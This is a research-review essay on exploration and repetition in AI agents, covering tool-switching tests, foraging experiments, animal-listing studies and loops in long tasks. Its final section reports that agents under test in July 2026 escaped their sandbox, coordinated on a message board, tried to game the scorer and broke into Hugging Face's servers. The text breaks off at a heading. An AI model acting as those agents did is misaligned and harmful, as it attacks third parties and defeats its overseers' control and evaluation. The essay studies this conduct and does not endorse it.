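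The timing of the change also affects what the scores measure. In the card tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues and Hao and colleagues, the rule changed only after the player had shown that it knew the old one, so a player who never learned a rule never faced a change. Ye and *Reflection-Bench* made changes at fixed times, so their scores combine failures to learn the current answer with failures to abandon the previous one.

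The effect of the added instruction partly supports this explanation. The instruction gave the scheduling agents roughly the same advice that the card sorters had, and the two stronger models then switched well. MiMo and Gemini received the same advice and still missed the working group, so switching well depends on ability as well as information.

### Open questions about small panels and simulated tools

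Ye notes that the models rated more capable by a general index were more likely to keep using the working group and more likely to benefit from the instruction. With only four models, this could easily be a coincidence or a result of how particular companies train their models. The additional runs with Claude Opus 4.8 fit the pattern, but there were only six of them. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it adapts quickly in unfamiliar games. Some agents perseverated in the tool test compared with a perfect player, but no people took the test, so we don't know whether agents perseverate more than a human assistant would with the same fifteen tools.

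The tools were simulated, but the agents gave little sign that this affected them. Ye searched the written reasoning of the two open-weight models for references to a benchmark, test or experiment, and found none in DeepSeek's 35,095 entries and 37 in MiMo's 44,240. A bigger difference from real work is that these tools failed completely and every time. Real tools time out occasionally, return only some of the data, or return plausible but outdated results. Staying with such a tool after one failure may be sensible, so an experimenter would need to calculate how many failures justify leaving before calling the choice to stay perseveration. Ye proposes testing unreliable tools next.

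There was also no penalty for extra calls. In real use, they take time and money, can run into usage limits, and make an intruder more likely to be noticed. GPT-5.5's habit of trying everything might be less worthwhile under those conditions, and nobody has tested whether it would then narrow its choices to the group that works or to one that doesn't.

Finally, every strategy in these experiments went from good to bad in a single step, so an agent could detect the failure by paying attention to its last few results. An agent that leaves a broken tool at once might still stay far too long with one whose results get a little worse each time.

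## Artificial agents tested against foraging theory

The marginal value theorem gives an exact time to leave a declining resource, so it should be easy to score whether an agent stays too long. The artificial agents tested this way have all been small networks trained for the purpose. No published experiment appears to have tested a prompted language model in a depleting patch with a known travel time and a calculated best time to leave. The nearest evidence comes from language models that list animals, move around a simulated grid, or decide when to stop work on a long task, and it is mixed.

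### Agents trained to forage

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues trained 12 agents this way in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), using a simulated world with two patches. An agent earned reward on every step it spent inside a patch, and the reward shrank by about 1% per step. Entering one patch fully restored the other. Each patch darkened as it ran down, so the agent could see the current rate of reward without keeping count.

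The researchers tested each agent after 120 million steps of training, running 50 episodes at each of four patch distances. On average, the agents stayed in a patch for 121.7 steps and then travelled for 57.7. They stayed 9.6 steps longer for every extra metre between patches. The theorem also predicts longer stays at greater distances, but the agents left 15.8 steps later than it prescribes.

Most of this excess came from the training goal, which discounted future rewards and so favoured staying over travelling to a fresh patch. When the researchers recalculated the best leaving point using each agent's discount rate, the average excess fell to 0.9 steps, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Discounting was also the best explanation for overharvesting in Kane and colleagues' rats, but Kane and colleagues had to infer it from the rats' behaviour, while the researchers here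 set it themselves.

The 15.8 figure probably understates how far the agents were from perfect foraging. The researchers calculated each agent's optimal leaving point from the average reward that agent actually earned. An agent that overstays or wanders earns less than it could, and a lower average makes the calculated leaving point later. With 57.7 steps of travel and a 1% decline, a perfect forager would leave after about 91 steps, about 30 steps sooner than these agents did. Staying the extra time would reduce the reward by only about 2%, so agents learning by trial and error had little reason to change.

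The researchers also looked inside one agent's network. Activity in part of it rose during each visit, and from soon after arrival it rose faster on visits that ended early. Someone able to read this activity would have had some warning of when the agent would leave.

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compared three learning methods in a two-dimensional game. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and uses those predictions to plan. PPO and R2D2 learn directly from experience. The game had two patches that were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, and their rewards again fell by about 1% per step. The trained agents ran 25 times at each distance, for 1,500 steps a run.

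By their formula, the best stay rises from about 24 steps at the shortest distance to about 40 at the longest. The DreamerV2 agent came close to the best stay at all four distances but tended to overstay at at least three of them. The discounting of 0.5% per step in its training would lengthen the best stay by less than two steps, because the journeys were so short. Fonseca and colleagues also point to the agent's partial view of the game and the randomness in its actions. PPO was far from the best stay at every distance, and it stayed longest where it should have left soonest. R2D2 failed to learn the task.

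Fonseca and colleagues have too little evidence for their conclusion that the ability to anticipate, rather than reward-seeking alone, produces efficient leaving. They tested only one saved agent per method, without tuning, and DreamerV2 differs from PPO in more than its world model. The agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained had no world model either, and they came close to the discounted optimum after 80 times as much training.

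Neither study provides much evidence about language models, because these agents had over a million steps of practice at a single task, while a language model starts a new task with only a prompt and what it learned in earlier training. However, the 2022 results show that a training goal can make an agent prefer staying, even when it learns its task well.

### Listing animals

Psychologists often ask people to name as many animals as they can in a few minutes. People tend to name several from one group, such as farm animals, then pause longer before jumping to another. In 2012, the psychologists Thomas Hills, Michael Jones and Peter Todd compared this to foraging. On their account, a group of related animals is a patch, and people leave it as it becomes depleted.

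Language models also list animals in clusters, and they tend to stay in a cluster longer than people do. *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models* (Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) compared 681 human lists with 2,285 lists from four Llama-3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On average, people switched category at 55% of steps and the models at 40%.

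Larger commercial models show a similar tendency. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compared animal lists from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models took smaller steps in meaning from one animal to the next than people did, varied the size of those steps more predictably, and covered a narrower range overall. Of the eight settings tested for the randomness of the models' word choice, some matched people on one measure or another, but none matched them on all three.

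These differences don't show that the models stayed too long. The people had three minutes, so they lost time when they ran short of farm animals. The models had no time limit and only had to produce a list of a given length. Paris-Colombo and colleagues also had the models, but not the human participants, play people from 30 occupations to make the lists more varied.

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, looked at what happens inside a model before it switches categories. They asked five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many different animals as they could, and ran each condition with 100 random seeds. They counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. On average, the models named between two and three animals before switching.

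For four of the models, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it is inclined to produce. Before each new animal, they took the 25 most strongly activated words and counted how many were animals from the current category that the model hadn't yet named. The lower this count, the more likely the model was to switch categories. In three of the four models, the count predicted switching better than the total number of animals left in the category, although in two of those three the advantage was clear only in the last layers.

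The researchers then tested whether internal activity causes switching. They found a direction in each model's activity that distinguished the moments before a switch from other moments. Adding activity in this direction raised the switching rate of Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the five models, from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 7%. Random changes of the same size had a clearly smaller effect. In a published example with reduced switching, the model kept returning to farm animals and pets and repeated several, even though it had been asked for different animals. Subtracting activity in this direction worked less consistently across models than adding it, and had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

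Even without steering, internal activity just before the next animal partly predicted a switch. For Gemma-2-9B, a simple classifier using that activity scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This method requires access to the model's internals, so it might help an agent's operator but not the target of an attack.

### Why switching on depletion doesn't test the theorem

A model can switch categories more often as the current one runs out, even if it never compares that category with what it could gain elsewhere. Suppose it picks its next animal at random from ten equally strong candidates. If eight of them belong to the current category, it will switch 20% of the time. When only two of the ten do, it will switch 80% of the time.

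The same objection applies to the work on people. *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging* showed that a random walk over a network of human word associations produces clusters and switches similar to those that Hills, Jones and Todd had attributed to strategic decisions. The experiments by Leckie and colleagues go further by finding internal activity that affects switching, but that activity may not involve comparing patches.

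The theorem predicts that an agent will leave a patch sooner when its surroundings are rich and later when travel takes longer. The animal-listing experiments can't test either prediction, because they set no average reward rate and no travel time. People take longer to think of the first animal in a new group, and this delay could serve as a travel time. For a language model, though, going from "cow" to "shark" takes up one place in the list, the same as going from "cow" to "pig". The model also gets no reward for each animal. There is therefore no best time to leave, so a low switching rate can't count as overharvesting.

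### Movement on a simulated grid

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. Language model agents moved around a 30 by 30 grid, could see only their immediate surroundings, and died if they ran out of energy. Each move used 2 units of energy, and each turn spent in place used 1. The agents had no stated goal.

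Agents running on several models moved long distances more often than a random walk would. How long they stayed in one place followed a power law, meaning that the longer an agent had stayed, the less likely it was to move on. Staying may have encouraged more staying, but a mixture of short stops in poor places and long stops in rich ones would produce the same pattern.

In a version with two rich areas, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled once they had plenty of energy and had reached the limit on reproduction, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Neither choice was clearly wrong, though settling may have been better because the energy sources grew back and moving used twice as much energy as staying. Masumori and Ikegami were studying survival behaviour and didn't calculate the best time to leave an area.

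*LLM-Foraging* (2026) gives language models a decision closer to patch leaving. Its simulated robots query a model after delivering food and after a long unsuccessful search, and the model can send them back to a place where they previously found food. Because the model is part of the robots' controller, better food collection would show that its output is useful, but not whether the robots leave each site at the best time.

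### Agents that stop too early

On long tasks, agents often stop too soon. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed recorded runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit. On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent chose to stop, typically after about a third of its time. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the limit.

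The agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. To see what they lost by stopping, the researchers compared each stopped run with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. By the deadline, those runs had gained 4.8 more points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The benchmarks counted only the best result and gave no credit for unused time, so stopping early was wasteful by their standard, though a customer paying for the computing time might prefer it.

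Stopping work differs somewhat from leaving a patch, because the agent doesn't move on to another one. But Zheng and colleagues also used the recorded runs to estimate the effect of abandoning a run in progress and spending its remaining time on a fresh attempt. They estimated that this would lower scores by 5.8 and 5.1 points. Progress came in jumps, and after a long stretch without improvement, another jump was less likely in the near future but no smaller when it came. The theorem assumes a steadily declining yield, so in tasks like these a temporary lack of progress is a poor reason to leave.

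The software around a model can also control when the agent leaves a patch. *PatchScout* (West and Dragut, 2026) describes a system that collects web pages on a theme, such as universities with autism support programmes. The system treats each set of search results, plus the pages reachable from them through links, as a patch. With ten results and eight links per page, a patch could contain about 5,850 pages if the system follows links three deep, so it needs a rule for when to start a new search.

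West and Dragut tried several rules for leaving a patch. Some compare the share of useful pages found so far in the patch with a fixed threshold or with the average from earlier patches. Others use the estimated chance that the best unvisited links will be useful, which is closer to the theorem because it concerns the next pages rather than the past ones. On four topics, PatchScout found more relevant pages, on more websites, than ordinary crawlers and research agents. A model that tends to stay too long might do well in such a system, but its performance would not show when it would choose to leave on its own.

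### The missing experiment

A direct test could be fairly simple. An agent has 600 steps to collect as many records as possible from an unlimited series of archives. Each query takes one step. The first query to an archive returns 100 records, and each later one returns fewer. The agent can leave at any time, but opening a new archive takes several steps, during which it collects nothing.

The table gives the best stay in four versions of the task, along with the cost of staying half as long again.

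| Fall in yield per query | Steps to open an archive | Best number of queries | Records lost by making 50% more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 6 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 12 | 12 | 5.2% |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 20% | 12 | 8 | 6.7% |

Both the travel time and the rate of decline have to vary, because an agent that always made eight queries per archive would look perfect in the last of these versions.

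If archives start with different yields, the experimenter can find the best leaving point with the method Kilpatrick and El Hady use for their simulated foragers. They guess the long-run average yield, calculate the average a forager would get by leaving every patch when its yield drops to that guess, and adjust the guess until the two match.

The test would also vary what the agent knows. In one condition, the prompt would give the starting yield, the rate of decline and the cost of opening an archive, so ignorance couldn't explain a long stay. But a strong model might calculate the best time to leave, especially if it can run code, and the result would then reflect its arithmetic more than any tendency to stay. A second condition would therefore leave the agent to discover these quantities, and its behaviour should be compared with that of an ideal learner that starts with the same information.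 It would also be useful to compare the agent with a simpler learner from Kilpatrick and El Hady's simulations, which tries leaving times from a fixed list and gradually favours those that bring the most reward.

To help explain why an agent stays too long, some runs could have the harness move it on automatically unless it asks to stay. If this removed the excess, the agent had probably been continuing by default rather than misjudging the archive. Other runs could replace the raw record of queries with a table of recent yields and the average so far, since presentation can make a large difference. Masumori and Ikegami's agents collected two to three times as much energy with a list of coordinates as with a map drawn in text characters.

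A fully informed agent would be overharvesting if, at both travel times, its average stay exceeded the best stay by more than the variation between runs could explain. The yield of its last query before leaving would also be below the best achievable long-run average. The final visit should not count, because the end of the budget cuts it short. If the agent overstayed when travel was short and left early when travel was long, it would be giving too little weight to travel rather than overharvesting in general. An agent that left at very irregular times would need a further check, because a forager that can't time its departures well may earn more by aiming to leave late.

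If an agent left on time when fully informed but stayed longer than an ideal learner would when it had to learn about its surroundings, it would probably be learning too slowly rather than reluctant to leave. People should do the same task through the same interface. Without that comparison, the experiment could show that a model overharvests, but not that it overharvests more than a person does.

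Researchers could then run a less controlled test on real websites by removing PatchScout's leaving rule and letting the model decide when to start a new search. PatchScout already labels each page as relevant or not, so if researchers collected enough pages beyond the points where the model left, they could estimate when it should have moved on.

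## Repetition in long tasks and what causes it

Agents repeat themselves a lot in long tasks, but much of the repetition researchers have counted involves actions that failed or returned an answer the agent already had, rather than over-exploitation of something that worked. Experiments suggest that agents repeat themselves because they use the record of past steps poorly and because training doesn't penalise repetition. Less evidence supports the idea that they simply copy their own earlier text.

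### What the records show

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 15 models on tasks with hidden rules. In one, the agent has up to 200 steps to switch on a set of lights, each of which responds only if certain others are on or off. In another, it has 120 steps to install compatible versions of software packages without knowing which versions conflict. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model on the lights task, solved 44% of the puzzles on average, while people solved 82%. It solved all of them when given the rules, so it struggled to discover the rules rather than to apply them.

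The researchers then read 47 of this model's failed runs and sorted the faults they found, allowing more than one per run. In 38 runs the agent explored too little and settled early on a poor strategy. In 27 it gathered useful information but later failed to retrieve or prioritise it. In 13 it kept repeating invalid actions despite clear feedback that they had failed. Only two runs showed an inability to plan.

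Exploring too little can mislead an agent about how the lights work. Suppose light 3 needs light 2 on and light 1 off. An agent that switches on light 2 and then finds that light 3 works may conclude that light 3 needs only light 2, and never test light 1. All 47 runs were failures by one model, though, so they can't show how often the same faults occur in successful runs.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents loop. The agent starts at one Wikipedia page and has to reach another within 30 clicks, choosing each time from up to 50 links. The shortest route takes 3 or 4 clicks in easy games, 5 or 6 in medium ones, and 7 or 8 in hard ones. The prompt lists every page the agent has visited so far. The researchers counted a loop whenever the agent visited any page more than once, and a recovery if an agent that looped still reached the target.

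| Model and difficulty | Games with a loop | Looping games that the model still won | All games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, easy | 13% | 62% | 95% |
| Kimi K2, medium | 73% | 29% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, medium | 73% | 17% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard | 86% | 10% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, hard | 92% | 12% | 18% |

In one hard game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page for an Indian village. On its eighth move it reached the page for Bawal, the subdistrict that contains the village. It then spent most of its remaining moves going back and forth between the pages for Bawal and the nearby town of Rewari.

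The table implies that Gemini 3 Pro won practically every game in which it never revisited a page. This is weaker evidence that loops cause failure than it looks, because a game that is going badly lasts longer, which gives the agent more chances to revisit a page. A revisit can also be sensible, as when a player backs out of a dead end. These games don't show whether people would loop less, because the only human comparison used games so easy that people won 98.5% of them and all three models tested won every one.

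In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models explore three artificial worlds with hidden rules, typically using more than 60 tool calls per run. They call it in-context locking when an agent fixes on early assumptions or habits and keeps a poor strategy to the end. As evidence, they measured token entropy, which is low when a model assigns nearly all the probability to one next word or part of a word. GLM-4.5's entropy fell during a run and rose slightly at the end.

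This is weak evidence of locking. An agent that is learning the rules should also become surer of what to write, and text in a fixed format gets easier to predict as examples build up. The measure also applies to the agent's words rather than its actions, and an agent can describe many different actions in predictable words.

### Repeating what worked and repeating what failed

These studies count several different behaviours. The 38 runs in which Gemini explored too little come closest to over-exploitation, because the agent settled for a strategy that only partly worked. The 13 runs with repeated invalid actions are action loops. An agent that alternates between two Wikipedia pages is also in a loop, since neither page is getting it to the target.

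*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies another case, in which a call works but repeating it returns nothing new. It defines a loop as a tool call that is identical to an earlier one in the same run and returns an identical result. One agent in the study had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for the next unvisited server and got the position (3, 0). It ran the same search twice more and got the same answer, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. It marked the server later in the run.

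None of these counts isolates perseveration (continuing a successful strategy after it stops working) or overharvesting (staying too long with a declining resource), so a high loop rate is poor evidence of either. Ye's test with disabled tools does isolate perseveration.

### Copying earlier steps

Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was more likely to repeat its latest call when that call was deleted from its record. At each of 300 points from the model's runs, they had it choose its next action eight times with the call in the record and eight times with it deleted. It repeated the call in 3.3% of choices when the call was there and in 48.8% when it was missing. This is evidence against the idea that agents repeat actions mainly because language models continue the text they receive. If that were the main cause, having an action in the record should make the agent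 more likely to choose it again.

They also examined 150 points at which the agent had really looped, and varied the record in more ways.

| What the prompt contained | How often the agent chose the call |
|---|---|
| The history before it first made the call | 73.7% |
| The same, with a note that it had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% |
| The same, with a note that also gave the result the call would return | 29.0% |
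| The history just after it first made the call | 4.9% |
| The full history up to the loop | 16.5% |
| The full history with the earlier call deleted | 53.3% |

Mentioning the call without its result did not change how often the agent chose it, which also counts against copying. Including the result discouraged a repeat, most strongly right after the call. By the time the agent looped, more text had accumulated and the effect was weaker.

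Evidence from changing how the model picks its words supports the same conclusion. A repetition penalty makes words that have already appeared less likely, so it should reduce loops if copying causes them. When the harness was also summarising old steps, the penalty instead raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 65.7%. Choosing words more randomly raised it to 63.3%. Each change made runs about two steps longer, which accounts for some of the increase.

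These tests don't rule out copying altogether. The deletion test removed the record of only one call, and a prompt showing the same call ten times in a row might have a different effect. Xu and colleagues' results with shorter histories would fit that idea. Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 65.8% of the package tasks when the prompt could hold 200 turns of history, 76.7% with 100 turns and 70.8% with 50.

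However, the package tasks end after 120 steps. If a turn is one step, limits of 150 and 200 turns both covered the whole history, yet the model scored 70.0% with one and 65.8% with the other, so differences of a few points are probably noise. The experiment also measured success rather than repetition, and a shorter history could help by removing irrelevant text.

### Failing to use the record

The deletion test helps explain why agents loop more when the harness condenses their history. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks. The model looped in 29.0% of the tasks when it kept its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised older steps once the history passed 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words). Summarising also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate from 33.1% to 61.9% on the tasks long enough to trigger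 a summary.

Those limits are very tight, and Gemini's was only 1,400 tokens. Even the official ARC-AGI-3 harness kept roughly ten times as much text as Qwen3-8B had. The rates in these experiments therefore don't apply to agents with higher limits, although those agents also lose information once a task is long enough.

Lost information doesn't fully explain the repetition either. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its prompt. Three versions of the summary that added a list of past actions still left loops in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs.

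The researchers then added a blocker, which refused to run any repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already run in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and the runs were hardly any shorter. Some of these proposals may have been reasonable, because a call can return something new once the agent has changed its environment.

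Stronger models can notice a loop and still stay in it. Ziomek and colleagues read the written reasoning from 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly all the games with loops, the model acknowledged returning to the same page, and in many it kept alternating between neighbouring pages until it ran out of moves. In one game, Gemini clicked from the Parthenon to Athens at step 9 and again at step 15, for much the same reasons. At step 26 it pointed out the loop, chose Ephesus instead, and later won.

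An agent that recognises a loop has read its record but may lack a better idea, as Karim and Keon's laboratory agents did when they ran short of new candidates. The server-counting agent, by contrast, always had a useful next step available.

### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning usually rewards agents for completing the task, so an agent loses little by repeating an action if it still finishes within its step limit. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, tested whether a small penalty would change this behaviour. They trained two copies of a small Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it away. Both earned a reward for finishing, but one also lost a fortieth of that reward whenever a step returned an observation it had already seen in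 the same run.

After 100 rounds of training, 59.3% of the unpenalised agent's steps returned a repeated observation, compared with 37.0% for the penalised one. The penalised agent also found the object it needed in 87.5% of runs, compared with 76.6% for the unpenalised agent. After its first invalid action, it made less than half as many further invalid actions as the unpenalised agent did. The results were similar in rooms that neither agent had seen in training.

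The two agents had the same starting point and settings apart from the penalty, so this is good evidence that the reward affects repetition. The comparison shows that ordinary training leaves much of the habit in place, but it doesn't show that ordinary training creates it.

An agent can have a high success rate and still repeat itself often. The researchers trained another agent with GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't use their penalty. It completed 89% of chores in familiar rooms, but 45% of its steps repeated an earlier action or observation. With longer training, the agent with the penalty had a repetition rate of 12%. On a simulated shopping site, however, the rates were 43% without the penalty and 41% with it, so the benefit depends on the task.

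Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, using examples from its own runs. Whenever the model looped and later did something different, they labeled the looping action as the bad choice and the first new, non-looping action as the good one. They then trained it on 8,000 such pairs to prefer the good choice at the point where it had looped. With summaries in use, its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and it proposed a call it had already run in only 13.6% of tasks. Training on random pairs of actions from its own runs didn't reduce loops, so the improvement came from identifying the loops.

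The trained model mostly learned to avoid the repeated call, not what to do instead. In 250 runs frozen just before a loop, the untrained model's next action was the recorded way out 20.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the trained model. The trained model submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the untrained model. Training shortened the average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%.

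Stopping earlier leaves less time to repeat actions, but that explains only part of the fall in loops. Between the sixth and tenth steps, 22.3% of the untrained model's actions were loops, compared with 4.1% of the trained model's. Most of this small model's looping, then, wasted steps without causing it to fail. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, each solved about seven percentage points more tasks after the same kind of training, so loops probably did cause some of their failures.

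Making better individual choices doesn't necessarily help an agent that is lost. Ziomek and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to pick the best link one click at a time. Its success rate in easy games rose from 22.5% to 67.5%, but it still won none of the hard ones.

### Noisier observations in a lockbox

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found that an agent can do better when it sees the results of its actions less accurately. They tested the agent on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that can block one another. The agent had 20 moves to work out the order in which to move the parts and free the target part.

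On a real robot, OpenAI's o1 succeeded in eight of ten attempts whether it received photographs, photographs with depth information, or an exact description of each part's position. It misread the outcome of about 22% of moves with plain photographs and only 5% with the exact description. Even so, its successful attempts took at most 11 moves with plain photographs, compared with at most 15 with the description.

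To test whether the errors were helping, the researchers simulated the puzzle with GPT-4o and, in a set share of cases, reported the opposite of what an action had done. GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of attempts when all reports were accurate and in about two thirds when 40% were false. The false reports also reduced the share of attempts in which it repeated a sequence of three or more actions by about 26%, from roughly 80%. When more than 40% of reports were false, success fell again and loops became more common.

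Zenkri and Brock suggest that an agent repeats itself when a part won't move because an accurate report shows it the same situation as before, with nothing new to prompt a different choice. A false report changes what the agent sees and may end the repetition.

The link between loops and success is only a correlation, though, and probably arises partly because early success leaves less time for a sequence to recur. If half the reports had been false, they would have carried no information about what had happened, so GPT-4o did best when its feedback was close to uninformative. This mainly shows how badly it used accurate feedback. Randomness alone isn't a dependable remedy either, since making Qwen3-8B's word choices more random increased its loop rate.

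### Detecting loops automatically

Researchers disagree on which repeats a detector should count.

| Study | What counts as repetition |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The same call with the same result, anywhere in the run |
| Xu and colleagues | The same action in the same situation, repeated at once without progress |
| Ziomek and colleagues | Any page visited more than once |
| Zenkri and Brock | A sequence of at least three actions that occurs at least twice |
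| Dupty and colleagues | A step that repeats an earlier action or observation |

OpenHands, a software framework for coding agents, uses a stricter rule. According to Chen and colleagues, it flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Because of these differences, loop rates from different studies can't be compared directly.

A broad rule for detecting repetition catches a lot of harmless behaviour. When Qwen3-8B had its full history, its odds of failing a task were about 1.6 times as high if the run contained an exact loop. Near-duplicates, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different inputs, were more common in the tasks it solved, and an agent that tries neighbouring inputs is often investigating. A detector that ignores results also catches harmless calls. When summaries were used, 10.6% of Qwen3-8B's steps repeated an earlier call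 and got a new result, which a blocker would have hidden by returning the old one.

A harness that detects a loop still needs a way to respond. Chen and colleagues tried three responses when a detector judged Qwen3-8B to be stuck. A reminder left the loop rate almost unchanged, at 58.7% compared with 57.3% without it, and asking the model to criticise its own work gave 55.3%. Ending the run saved about two steps per task but lowered the success rate from 25.1% to 21.7%, perhaps because some stuck agents would have recovered.

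### Which causes are likely to fade

Poor use of the record looks like the easiest cause to remove. Chen and colleagues trained models to reduce it without human labels or correct answers, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of tasks. After training on CodeGym alone, Qwen3-8B's loop rate on a set of web research questions fell from 22.4% to 6.4%. Looping was harder to reduce in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, where a version of the model with more varied training still looped in 83.5% of tasks, down from 96.5%.

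Larger models don't automatically make better use of their histories. With their full histories, the three Qwen3 models looped in 29.0%, 33.3% and 26.0% of CodeGym tasks, in order of size. Developers may have to train against repetition directly, and the penalty that Dupty and colleagues used is easy to add. Longer context windows should reduce the loops that summaries cause, at least until agents take on longer tasks.

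Looping for lack of a better idea may take longer to disappear from newer models, because it depends on how hard the task is for the model. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy Wikipedia games and 86% of hard ones. A better model will find some of today's hard games easy, but it may still loop on tasks at the limit of its ability. The next version, Gemini 3.1, won 29% of the hard games, compared with 23% for Gemini 3.

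There is little evidence on the newest models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments from October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of CodeGym tasks when given its full history. When given summaries, it failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't. None of the six studies tested GPT-6 Astra, but its efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it rarely loops there.

Training against loops may also fail to reduce over-exploitation, because the methods used by Chen and colleagues and by Dupty and colleagues act only on exact repeats. In many of the 38 Gemini runs with too little exploration, the agent may have settled on a poor strategy while varying its actions. An agent that does this could avoid every penalty and never try anything better.

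## What misbehaving agents did in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond the limits of their test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The intrusion left a large record of what agents do when they choose their own strategies against a real defender, though nobody designed it to measure exploration. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join an attack that had started to succeed. The agents also tried thousands of approaches that failed, and kept replacing them with others.

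The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do, and it launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for other ways to get a passing score. On July 8 they began leaving one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

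*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers the same days of the intrusion from the target's side, using logs the company recovered from an outside machine the agents had taken over.

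### Convergence on a method that worked

About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most didn't join at the first opportunity. On the morning of July 10, one agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Some agents tried to use them that day, but most of the effort on the board still went into other projects.

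At about 04:40 UTC on July 11, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to return data they should have kept private. A second agent reproduced the method and posted its version, and hundreds of agents then left other work for the attack. Participation rose steeply from about 20% of the agents on the board, and over 90% of the 533 agents active there in this period quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon the attack accounted for about 60% of the board's messages and files.

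Agents following a sound decision rule would also have moved towards the attack. The greedy agent described earlier can commit to an option after a single lucky success, but most of these agents moved only after a second agent had confirmed the first one's result. The order of events doesn't prove that the confirmation caused the move, but it is consistent with the agents weighing evidence.

Some of the 90% also had little work of their own to give up. OpenAI started more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and those that reached the board while the attack was underway joined the attack almost at once. They took up what most of the messages they saw were about, rather than abandoning a project of their own for a better one.

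It is unclear whether too many agents joined. The five-hundredth agent working on one target probably adds less than the fifth, and one of the board's main coordinators had already complained of "too many duplicate efforts" on earlier projects. But the attackers divided the work into what they called lanes, which may have limited duplication. Nobody has calculated how many agents should have stayed on other projects, so the figures are evidence of convergence but not of over-exploitation.

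Relative to the agents' goal of passing the test, joining the attack was closer to exploration than to exploitation. The method had given agents access to Hugging Face, but it hadn't helped any of them pass. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, allowing several motives for each. Under this classification, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help and were just looking for something interesting.

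In one respect the agents exploited too little. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the test's answers. They didn't rely on those answers, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each one. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so submitting the answers would have earned full marks. An agent's run ended when it submitted, so no agent could try this and report its score to the others. The group spent the following days on elaborate projects to get round the check they expected.

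### A wide search with many failures

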